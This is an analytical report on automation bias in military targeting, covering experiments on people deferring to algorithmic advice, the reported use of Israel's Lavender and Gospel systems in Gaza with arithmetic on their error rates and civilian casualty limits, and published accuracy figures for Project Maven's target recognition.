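*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9%, and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0%. The trial counts include trials in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

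This is good evidence that the cadets were less easily misled in this task, but weaker evidence that military training was the reason. They got 77% correct in practice, against 52% for the civilians, and took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians did. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Adjusting for practice scores makes skill a less likely explanation, but it cannot rule out other differences between volunteers at a military academy and young people in nine countries.

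Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in a force whose claims about testing are true. But in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets were relying on the description alone. An army that overstates how well it has tested a system could mislead even careful officers.

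### Reversing a decision to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found the highest rates of deference, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students in a laboratory and then with 423 American adults online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with either an enemy or a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had.

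A robot that had introduced itself as fallible gave its opinion, which disagreed with the participant's in half of the trials, regardless of who was right. The participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
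| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions on firing that went against the first identification, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference, and making it more humanlike had only a small effect. Participants' own judgments mattered more, as they were more likely to change their minds if they had been unsure or thought the robot was intelligent. They were also less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that they took the simulation seriously.

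These people over-trusted the robot. The usual definition of automation bias also includes ignoring better evidence, but they had only a fading memory of the symbol, which had disappeared. The online group rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Deferring to the robot would have been sensible if those ratings had been right, but they had no feedback during the task that could have corrected their estimates.

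The aircraft experiment gives very different numbers, partly because its rates for wrong advice include trials in which a participant had already made the same mistake and so had nothing to reverse. But participants in the easier aircraft rounds could also compare the advice with a picture, whereas Holbrook's participants could not look again. A reviewer who can open the original video or intercepted call can check a recommendation against it, but one who sees only a name, a score and the recommendation is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

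### What time pressure does

None of these experiments shortened only the time limit and counted how many of the machine's errors people missed. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so we can't tell whether time pressure caused the increase. Some of the extra changes were corrections.

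*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System for Strike Planning* tests the matter more directly. Participants matched Tomahawk missiles to missions with the help of automation, and the researchers changed the time requirements towards the end of the exercise. Under time pressure, participants used the automation significantly more often, but their approach to the problem did not change significantly. Greater use does not necessarily mean less checking, because a planner who is short of time may leave the tedious calculations to the automation and use the time saved to examine the plan.

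The case that a faster tempo weakens checking therefore rests mostly on reasoning. If finding an error requires reading a second source, a reviewer without time to read it can find the error only by luck. This is hard to dispute, but it does not establish how quickly detection falls as reviewers get less time. The rate probably differs between a radar track, whose speed an operator can read in a second, and an inference about a man's role in an armed group.

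### Expertise, accountability and a second person

Experience with a machine does not by itself protect people from its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues examined automation in aviation in a 2024 study and concluded that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. They recommended keeping designs consistent across upgrades, so that experienced users do not apply habits learned on an earlier version.

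Experience of doing the work without the machine may help more. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising research on wrong algorithmic scores, says that people override bad recommendations more successfully when they can consider other information and have the authority to act on it. This was more feasible when they had experience of making the decision without an automated system. This is a reason for armed forces to keep teaching analysts to build a target file from raw intelligence, even after software does most of it.

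Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some professional pilots in a flight simulator that they would have to answer for their performance, but this did not significantly change how well they did. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make people check, or conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The experiment offers little support for the idea that requiring a signature on an approval form will by itself produce a careful review.

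The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. This is a good reason to treat crews' recollections with caution, as the inquiry into the *Vincennes* did when it compared them with the ship's tapes.

Adding a second person may not help either. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions that participants followed, but not the number of events they missed when the automation failed to report them. Such training can prompt people to double-check a message on the screen, but it gives them nothing specific to check when no message appears.

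Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" can mislead, because it suggests that the user has the wrong attitude and that training or new procedures will fix it. They say several mechanisms can produce the same error.

### Explanations and independent judgement

Explaining a recommendation can make it more convincing even when it is bad. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. It also found that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. A link to the recording the software used may help a reviewer more than a paragraph explaining the software's conclusion.

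Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's advice. The system can require a period of thought first, or show the advice only when someone asks for it. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-trust, although the task was planning healthy meals.

Holbrook's own results suggest that an independent first answer is not enough. All the participants answered before they got the robot's advice, and most still reversed their answers when it disagreed. People in the aircraft experiments also answered first but changed their answers less often. Nobody in either study saw the advice before answering, so we cannot tell how much answering first helped. It probably helps most when a person who disagrees with the machine can go back to the evidence and settle the question.

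Forced judgement also takes up the time the software is meant to save, because an analyst who must examine the raw intelligence before seeing the software's proposal takes nearly as long as one who has no recommendation. A force could instead require this only for a random sample of proposals. That would miss most errors, but it would show how often the software and an independent analyst disagree.

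### People who distrust the machine

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report the opposite error, "algorithm aversion", or a failure to follow correct advice, in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians'. They conclude that people rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. The figures are a doubtful measure of distrust, because the number of trials suggests that they include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The researchers say they cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from people's confidence in their first answer.

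More of the cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the civilians leaned toward agreeing. The cadets were also more worried than the civilians that AI is dangerous, but more excited about it.

People may be particularly unwilling to take moral advice from a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, participants often doubted that a robot adviser could understand right and wrong. One called it "useful for intel" but did not trust its advice. None said they had followed it blindly. But these are participants' own accounts of their reasons. A person who rejects a machine's moral advice may also still accept its identification of fighters in a building, and moral judgements in targeting often depend on such factual claims.

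Distrust also causes mistakes, as when an analyst rejects a correct warning that a target is a school. A test that counts only the bad recommendations people accepted would give the highest score to someone who rejected every recommendation.

### How far the results apply to combat

Students and online volunteers have little at stake, which may make them careless. They also have no training in the work and no commander or lawyer to consult. This suggests that professionals would catch more errors, and the cadets' results are consistent with that. But the cadets, who looked at drawings of aircraft for course credit, were not tired or frightened and did not face hundreds of cases in a shift. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble military target identification, and they call for tests with soldiers and police.

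The machines in most of these experiments were also wrong far more often than a military force would tolerate. Advice was wrong in about half of the aircraft trials, and the robot was no more accurate. People tend to check less when a system is nearly always right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote a review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation bias with aids of consistently high accuracy than with aids whose accuracy varied. Experiments with frequent errors could therefore make human checking look better than it would be in service, even if the participants were less skilled than real analysts.

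These differences have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger, so the percentages from the experiments should not be used in an estimate for a real targeting cell. The experiments are better at showing which conditions matter, such as whether the reviewer can see the original evidence.

### An invented example of review time

Suppose that a force has 20 reviewers who each work a 12-hour shift, giving them 14,400 minutes a day in total. They have 144 minutes per target if the software proposes 100 targets a day, and 14.4 minutes if it proposes 1,000. Suppose also that 10% of proposals are wrong, and that reviewers detect 80% of the errors at the slower pace but only 20% at the faster one. These detection rates are assumptions, not experimental findings.

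| | 100 a day | 1,000 a day, same detection | 1,000 a day, lower detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per proposal | 144 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors detected | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 20 | 80 |

Undetected errors rise fortyfold, from 2 to 80 a day. Having ten times as many proposals accounts for a factor of ten, and poorer checking for a further factor of four. Hiring 180 more reviewers would restore the 144 minutes, but even if reviewers caught 80% of errors, they would still miss 20 a day. To get back to two, developers would also have to cut the share of wrong proposals from 10% to 1%.

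The assumed fall in detection could be far too large. Fourteen minutes is much longer than the seconds participants had in the aircraft experiment, and detection might hardly change if the evidence is on the screen and takes ten minutes to read. But even 144 minutes might be too short if a proper check means asking for a new drone flight or finding someone who knows the neighbourhood.

A force could replace the assumptions with data by planting known errors among the proposals in an exercise with its own reviewers and software. If each error is an independent trial, about 250 planted errors at each tempo would be enough to measure a detection rate of around 80% to within five percentage points. With errors in 10% of proposals, each tempo would require 2,500 proposals, which would take the 20 reviewers two and a half days at the faster tempo and 25 days at the slower one. Planting errors in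 a larger share of proposals would save time but might make the reviewers more alert than usual.

The 10% figure would have to come from a separate source, such as having people who have not seen the software's output investigate a random sample of proposals. The exercise should also record how many correct proposals the reviewers reject. Otherwise, commanders could not tell whether reviewers were good at spotting errors or were just rejecting more proposals.

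## Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza

About two weeks into the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence staff reportedly checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom a targeting program called Lavender had marked as militants. They judged about 90% of the marks correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence on each person. This account comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call that relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of what the officers said.

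The officers described very quick reviews, which could be a sign of over-trust. But they also said commanders knew roughly how often the software was wrong and accepted it. More sceptical reviewers would not have changed the commanders' decision.

### What each program reportedly does

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures to attack. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, drew on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said the program's recommendations included the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. According to the NZ Herald, soldiers also used image recognition to search years of satellite footage for small changes that might indicate a buried rocket launcher or a new tunnel. A former military leader who worked on the systems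 said this cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets the recommendations, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the army's target bank.

Lavender marks people as suspected militants. Abraham's sources said it gave almost everyone in Gaza, a territory of 2.3 million people, a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known militants and then searched for them in everyone else. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had published a guide to building such a "target machine". His examples of suspicious characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. The guide does not name Lavender, so it is not certain that Lavender used these characteristics.

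Woodcock and Rehak (2026), who wrote a legal study of Lavender, explained how the software learns in an interview titled *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*. Rehak, a computer scientist, called the method positive-unlabeled learning. The software learns from data on confirmed militants and on a much larger number of people whose status is unknown. Because the data include no confirmed civilians, developers cannot use them to count how many civilians the software marks as militants. They need a separate check, such as the sample.

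For a suspected junior militant, Abraham's sources described the following steps:

1. Lavender gives the person a score above the threshold that the army has set.
2. An officer confirms that the person is a man.
3. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerts an officer when the man enters his family's home.
4. Another program estimates how many civilians are in the house, and an officer compares the estimate with the number the army permits.
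5. The air force bombs the house, sometimes hours later.

The Guardian published the same testimony in McKernan and Davies (2024), *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*. This does not confirm Abraham's report, because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). The NZ Herald's article provides more useful support, as it also describes Lavender as producing a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group.

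### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, gave the best-known figures on the speed of target production in a 2023 interview with the Israeli news site Ynet. He said that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". He was talking about the operation of May 2021, more than two years before the present war in Gaza.

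Great Reporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) calculates that 100 targets a day, sustained for a full year, would be an increase of 72,900% over the old rate, but notes that the figures count proposed targets, not strikes. The 2021 operation lasted only 11 days, so at 100 a day the machine would have produced at most about 1,100 targets, which is still 22 years of work at the old rate. However, the old rate cannot describe all the army's target production, since the army struck more than 5,000 targets in Gaza in 2014 alone.

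+972's figures for targets struck give a better idea of how the war itself changed:

| Operation | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

In 2021 the army had the Gospel but struck no more targets per day than in 2012. The big increase in daily strikes came in 2023. Intelligence sources told +972 that the air force had run out of targets of military value within a few weeks in 2014 and 2021. It did not run out in 2023, and +972 suggests that the Gospel may be the reason.

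The army had also changed what it was willing to strike. Of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days, it classed 1,329 as "power targets", a category that includes residential towers and public buildings. +972's sources said the army bombed these mainly to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. Officers could also now mark the home of any Hamas fighter as a target, whatever his rank. Widening the definition of a target this far would increase the number of targets even if the software stayed the same.

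The people producing targets were under pressure to produce more. One source in the army's target division said, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". A senior intelligence officer whom Abraham calls B. said superiors shouted at his team to bring more targets. On days when the team had too few, it lowered the score at which Lavender marked someone.

### What the IDF denies

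The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of people the IDF could lawfully attack. Under IDF directives, analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and commanders must assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually.

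The army had described the Gospel in similar terms. In a post on 2 November 2023, covered by OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), it said that an analyst decides whether to pass on each recommendation. According to Great Reporter, the army added in June 2024 that an authorised officer must also approve the target and that its data tools do not generate orders for strikes.

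The dispute over Lavender is about what it does, since its existence is not contested. UPI (2024) reported that an IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended its use within days of the investigation. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to footage Abraham obtained. He added that people still make the final decisions. His account is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial, unless he meant a different system or one the army had since stopped using.

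The two accounts of human review are easier to reconcile, and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to do so. The IDF's statement cites what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. Both could be true if officers ignored the directives, or if commanders accepted a few seconds' work as an independent examination. The IDF could help settle the matter by publishing how long analysts spent on each person and how many proposals they rejected. The British defence think tank RUSI concludes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems. On the available evidence, RUSI thinks the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

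### Twenty seconds per target

The figure of 20 seconds comes only from B., who estimated that he spent about that long on each target and said he did "dozens of them every day". Other officers also said that the army required little checking for junior militants. Later accounts, including TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, from Turkey's state broadcaster, present B.'s estimate as an average for the whole army.

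In those 20 seconds B. checked that the person was male, usually by listening to a voice. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant Lavender had probably made a mistake. But the check could not catch mistakes that happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and according to B., most of Lavender's mistakes were of this kind.

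By his own figures, B. also seems to have had time for longer checks. At 20 seconds each, 60 targets take 20 minutes, whereas an eight-hour shift would have allowed eight minutes for each. He no doubt had other work, but the number of names alone does not explain so short a check. The main reason seems to be that the army had decided more time was unnecessary, whereas in the invented example of 20 reviewers, the number of proposals limited the time for each check.

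He said that officers had checked more carefully at first and stopped once the system seemed to be right most of the time. Complacency develops the same way in an individual operator, but here it became the procedure for everyone. Abraham's sources said that after the sample, the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's judgement as an order.

### What the 90% figure measured

Abraham does not give the exact size of the sample. If the checkers examined 300 people and found 90% of the marks correct, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be:

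1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points

The true precision would then probably lie between 86.6% and 93.4%. If the same rate applied to all 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked, about 2,400 to 5,000 of them would have been marked wrongly. Checking 1,200 people would halve the margin of error. But sampling error matters much less than changes in what the army was measuring.

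According to Abraham, the sample measured whether people were affiliated with Hamas. B. spoke as if it measured whether they belonged to Hamas's military wing, a much narrower group, since Hamas also ran Gaza's government. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted police officers as correctly marked. If they judged 270 of 300 people to be correctly marked, for example, and 30 of those 270 were police or civil defence workers, only 240 of the 300, or 80%, would be actual militants.

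Nobody has published what records the checkers consulted or whether they saw Lavender's score first. A checker who relied on a phone's old contacts would confirm Lavender's mark on a man who had only recently been given the phone.

A sample measures Lavender's precision only for the people it has marked when the sample is taken. B. said that the threshold moved, and that Lavender marked 37,000 people only "at its peak". When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Suppose Lavender had marked 20,000 people, with 90% precision, when the checkers took their sample. If a lower threshold then added 17,000 people, only half of them militants, the list would contain 18,000 + 8,500 = 26,500 militants out of 37,000, and precision would fall to 72%.

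There is also reason to doubt that Lavender could have been 90% accurate at its peak, when it had marked 37,000 people. +972 reported that Israel put Hamas's strength in Gaza at about 30,000. Ninety per cent of 37,000 is 33,300, so Lavender would have had to mark every member of Hamas and at least 3,300 members of Islamic Jihad. The estimate of Hamas's strength is rough, and Islamic Jihad might have had many more than 3,300 members. Still, a program that works from phone records and social contacts is unlikely to find nearly all the members of a secretive organisation.

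Mass displacement can make changes of address useless for identifying militants. According to UN figures quoted by +972, the fighting had displaced 1.7 million people, about three-quarters of Gaza's population, by late November 2023. If 30% of militants but only 3% of other residents changed address often before the war, frequent moves would have been ten times as common among militants and therefore a useful clue. Once three-quarters of both groups had been forced to move, a change of address would no longer help tell them apart. Unless developers retrained the software, it would keep raising people's scores because they had fled. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, although Great Reporter notes that it did not have full access to Lavender's inputs.

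The army also lost one way of noticing a decline. In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after a strike whether they had killed the intended person and how many civilians had died with him. Abraham's sources said the army dropped this check for junior militants to save time. TRT Haber, summarising a later +972 investigation, says the army recorded everyone it killed as a terrorist if an algorithm had marked them as one. If so, the army would have recorded the killing of a wrongly marked person as a success.

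### From a marked person to a house

Even a correctly marked man might not be home when his house was bombed. "Where's Daddy?" could alert an officer in the evening that a target was home, but the aircraft might not arrive until the middle of the night. One source described a man who was at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Three officers said they had witnessed a strike on a private home whose intended target was not there.

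These errors multiply. If 90% of marks are correct, the software links 85% of those men to the right house, and 80% of them are still inside when the bomb falls, the share of strikes that hit a militant is:

0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 61%

The last two rates are invented, but the sample of marked people could not have measured either. With these assumptions, each of the changes to the 90% figure is larger than the sampling error:

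| What changes | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 300 people checked | 86.6% to 93.4% of marks correct |
| Narrower definition of a militant | 30 of the 270 people passed were police or civil defence workers | 80% of marks correct |
| Lower threshold | Half of 17,000 added people are militants | 72% of marks correct |
| Uncertain location | 85% linked to the right house, 80% still there | 61% of strikes hit a militant |

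The estimate of how many civilians were in a house could also be wrong. According to Abraham's sources, a program took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house with ten residents counted as having five. To save time, the army no longer watched the house to see who was there.

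An accurate average for a neighbourhood can still undercount the people in the houses the army bombs. Suppose a street has 100 houses with ten residents each, and half the families have fled. The program estimates five people per house, but 50 houses are empty and 50 hold ten people each. The army strikes when tracking software shows that a man has come home, which he is most likely to do if his family is still there. It would therefore tend to strike the full houses and underestimate the number of civilians in each by half. Families from elsewhere sheltering in a house would make the undercount worse.

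TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death* describes another method, citing a Washington Post investigation. Before a planned bombing of 50 buildings in northern Gaza, software compared the number of active phones in the area with the estimated population. It approved the strike if less than 25% of the population seemed to be there. Soldiers told the Post that this ignored switched-off phones, children without phones and places with a poor signal. All of these make an area look emptier than it is.

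### Over-trust and knowingly accepted error

The testimony about Lavender only partly supports the common description of it as a case of automation bias. An officer who correctly expects a program to be wrong one time in ten has well-calibrated trust, as Lee and See use the term, but he may still make a terrible decision. Two sources knew that Lavender made errors. One, who had used it, said that "mistakes were treated statistically". The other defended the practice, saying that in war there was no time to investigate every target, so he was willing to live with the errors and with the deaths of civilians.

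Training, better displays or a warning about the error rate can help someone who trusts a machine too much, but they won't help an officer who already knows the error rate and has orders to proceed. Only his superiors can change those orders, by requiring more evidence before a strike or by refusing to bomb people on such uncertain grounds. We also don't know how much the officers trusted the program, since they may have doubted the targets they were ordered to approve.

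B. said he relied on Lavender partly because he trusted statistics more than he would trust a soldier whose friend had just been killed. Grief and anger can distort judgement, while a program applies the same rule to everyone. But nobody has reported the error rate of analysts investigating the same people by hand, so one cannot tell whether Lavender was better than such soldiers. People also shaped the program's rule by choosing its training data and moving its threshold under pressure for more targets.

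Commanders may still have over-trusted the program by relying on the 90% figure. If they knowingly accepted one error in ten, and precision then fell to 72% as the threshold was lowered, they would have been accepting nearly three errors in ten without knowing it. In that case, the senior people who relied on the figure would bear more responsibility than the officers who checked voices.

Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* summarises an Israel National News opinion article in which Amy Neustein defends automation. She argues that Israel needed speed because Hamas held more than 240 hostages, other enemies were attacking on several fronts, and foreign governments wanted the intense phase of the war to end quickly. American intelligence, by contrast, had almost two decades in Afghanistan to study its targets. Without automation, she says, Israel might have had to use less precise methods.

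Her argument is strongest for targets that posed an immediate threat, such as a crew preparing to launch rockets, and weaker for a junior militant asleep at home. The army also created much of the workload itself when it decided after 7 October to allow strikes on the homes of all members of Hamas's military wing. In earlier wars it had approved such strikes only for senior commanders, and officers could investigate a few dozen names individually.

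More checking might have been possible even then. Two hundred analysts working eight hours a day could spend half an hour on each of 37,000 people in about 12 days. The target division had hundreds of officers and soldiers, though they had other work. Half an hour might be too short for the lengthy investigation the army used to require, but a check longer than 20 seconds could still have covered who was currently using the phone, which B. described as the main source of error.

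### How much of the harm came from casualty limits

Two of Abraham's sources said the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in the first weeks for each junior militant that Lavender marked. For a senior commander, it sometimes permitted more than 100. One source said the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths in the attempt to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander. The IDF denies setting limits by category and says it does not strike when the expected civilian harm is excessive.

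For comparison, Abraham quotes Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air war against Islamic State. Gersten said the limit on expected civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

An officer called A. gave the example of one Hamas member in a house with ten civilians. Suppose the army makes 100 such strikes, everyone in each house dies, and ten of the marked men are not militants:

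| | Strikes | Militants killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of marks wrong, ten other civilians per house | 100 | 90 | 1,010 |
| No marks wrong, ten other civilians per house | 90 | 90 | 900 |
| 10% of marks wrong, one other civilian per house | 100 | 90 | 110 |

Perfect identification would reduce civilian deaths by 11%. Allowing only strikes with one expected civilian death would reduce them by 89%, if the army could still find as many opportunities to strike. It probably could not, so it would have killed fewer militants. B. said that when the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week, attacking became very difficult because families were at home. The army then raised the limit again.

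The timing also points to policy. +972 reported that about two weeks after the bombing began, the bodies of 1,903 children and around 1,000 women had already been counted in Gaza. The army had only just given general approval for Lavender's lists, although it had already used the program as an aid. Abraham's sources disagree about what happened next. One, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Another said that a few weeks into the war, the army put everyone Lavender had marked into the tracking systems. If E. is right, Lavender's automatic lists had little time to affect the bombing.

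But total deaths depend on the number of strikes as well as the casualty limit for each one. A limit of 20 permits at most 1,000 civilian deaths if the list has 50 names, and 20,000 if it has 1,000. Analysts working by hand could not have produced tens of thousands of names in a few weeks. The software probably did more harm by supplying so many targets than by misidentifying some of them. Speaking to Democracy Now!, Abraham blamed the combination of the targeting systems and an "extremely permissive" bombing policy.

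### Legal criticism and later investigations

The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, published an analysis noting that a 10% error rate could mean thousands of civilians misidentified as members of Hamas. The analysis also raised the question of proportionality, which applies even when the software has identified the right man. Human Rights Watch argued in its press release *Gaza* that Israeli forces would violate the laws of war if they acted on these tools without sufficient scrutiny and harmed civilians as a result. Serious violations, such as indiscriminate attacks committed with criminal intent, would be war crimes. To apply these conditional conclusions to a particular strike, investigators would need to know what the officer saw and checked.

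In 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *Naza*, a documentary in which soldiers describe the army's methods. It won a special jury prize at the Venice film festival. Abraham also wrote the 2024 investigation, so the film does not independently confirm it, though further witnesses can strengthen the case.

According to TRT Haber's summary of a later +972 investigation, the army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet two days into the bombing that his forces had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why it was not 5,000. When Halevi said these were the approved targets, Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets and told him to flatten buildings. TRT Haber is hostile to Israel and was reporting another outlet's work, so the exchange needs better support. If it took place, the demand for speed came from the top of the government before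 the army relied on Lavender's lists.

By August 2026, according to the same summary, the army had examined only about 150 cases and no senior officer had stood trial. Even if all 150 concerned the 15,000 targets struck in the first 35 days, they would cover about 1% of those targets. Great Reporter points out that the 10% error rate was the army's own figure and that nobody had independently audited it.

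## The measured accuracy of target recognition in Project Maven and Ukrainian drones

Project Maven, the US military's main program for finding targets with AI, has more published accuracy figures than Lavender. They range from less than 10% to about 80%, and they measure a simpler task than Lavender's, recognising an object in a picture.

### From drone video to a map of targets

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. In 2017 the deputy secretary of defense, Bob Work, set up a team under a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, to apply AI to military work, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* says the team sent its first product, which recognised objects in video from ScanEagle drones, to the Middle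 East that December.

Target recognition software learns from images in which people have marked and named the objects. It then draws a labelled box around anything in new video that resembles those examples. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven.

Manson described some of the early difficulties in the Democracy Now! interview *The AI War on Iran*. One of the first contractors, Clarifai, had previously used its software to recognise wedding cakes by their concentric circles. Maven's backers had hoped to distinguish men, women and children, but Microsoft found detailed categories too hard and settled for two, people and vehicles. Experienced drone analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, but the algorithms could not, partly because an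 object might cover only three pixels.

Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Palantir, a data company, took over as the main contractor and built the Maven Smart System. This platform puts the results of the recognition software on one map, along with radar, satellite images, intercepted signals and documents. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that US Central Command's version used 179 data sources in 2024. A strike can go through the system as follows:

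1. Recognition software marks a possible target with a yellow box.
2. A person checks the label.
3. The system lists aircraft or other weapons that could attack the target and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. A user chooses one and, with the necessary approval, orders the strike.
5. Sensors show the result on the same screen.

Maven has since added language models that can search documents, answer questions and suggest courses of action. American forces used the platform against Iran in 2026, and the Pentagon is making it a permanent program with its own budget line. But the published accuracy figures cover only target recognition.

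### What the accuracy figures measured

The most widely quoted accuracy figures are 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts. Military Times traces them to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. The analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where Manson had seen a demonstration of the system in about 2023, according to Tech Policy Press. The figures are therefore about three years old.

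Others come from Manson's book. *Point, click, destroy* gives two of them, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) repeats two more from an article in The Intercept.

| Date | Task and conditions | Accuracy | First source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | People, vehicles and types of building, a week into combat trials | About 80% | Defense One, as quoted by Trajectory Magazine |
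| First generation of models | New terrain and uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% | Manson's book, by way of Bot Mutiny |
| Not given | Afghanistan | 70% | Manson's book, as reviewed in *Point, click, destroy* |
| Not given | The same models in the Philippines | 30% | The same |
| 2021 | An experimental Air Force targeting program, separate from Maven | About 25% | An Air Force general, speaking to Defense One |
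| Published 2024 | Maven overall | About 60% | Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg |
| Published 2024 | Maven in bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% | The same |
| Published 2024 | Human analysts | 84% | The same |

These numbers do not form a trend. The 2017 test used a few broad categories, and someone guessing at random among people, vehicles and buildings would be right a third of the time. A test that required the exact type of vehicle would be much harder, so a better program could score lower on it.

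The comparison between Afghanistan and the Philippines is more useful because the models were the same. In Afghanistan, people stood out against dusty yellow ground. In the Philippines, they walked in front of thick green jungle, and accuracy fell by more than half. A commander who had seen the software work in Afghanistan would have had good reason to trust it there, but little basis for predicting how well it would work in the jungle.

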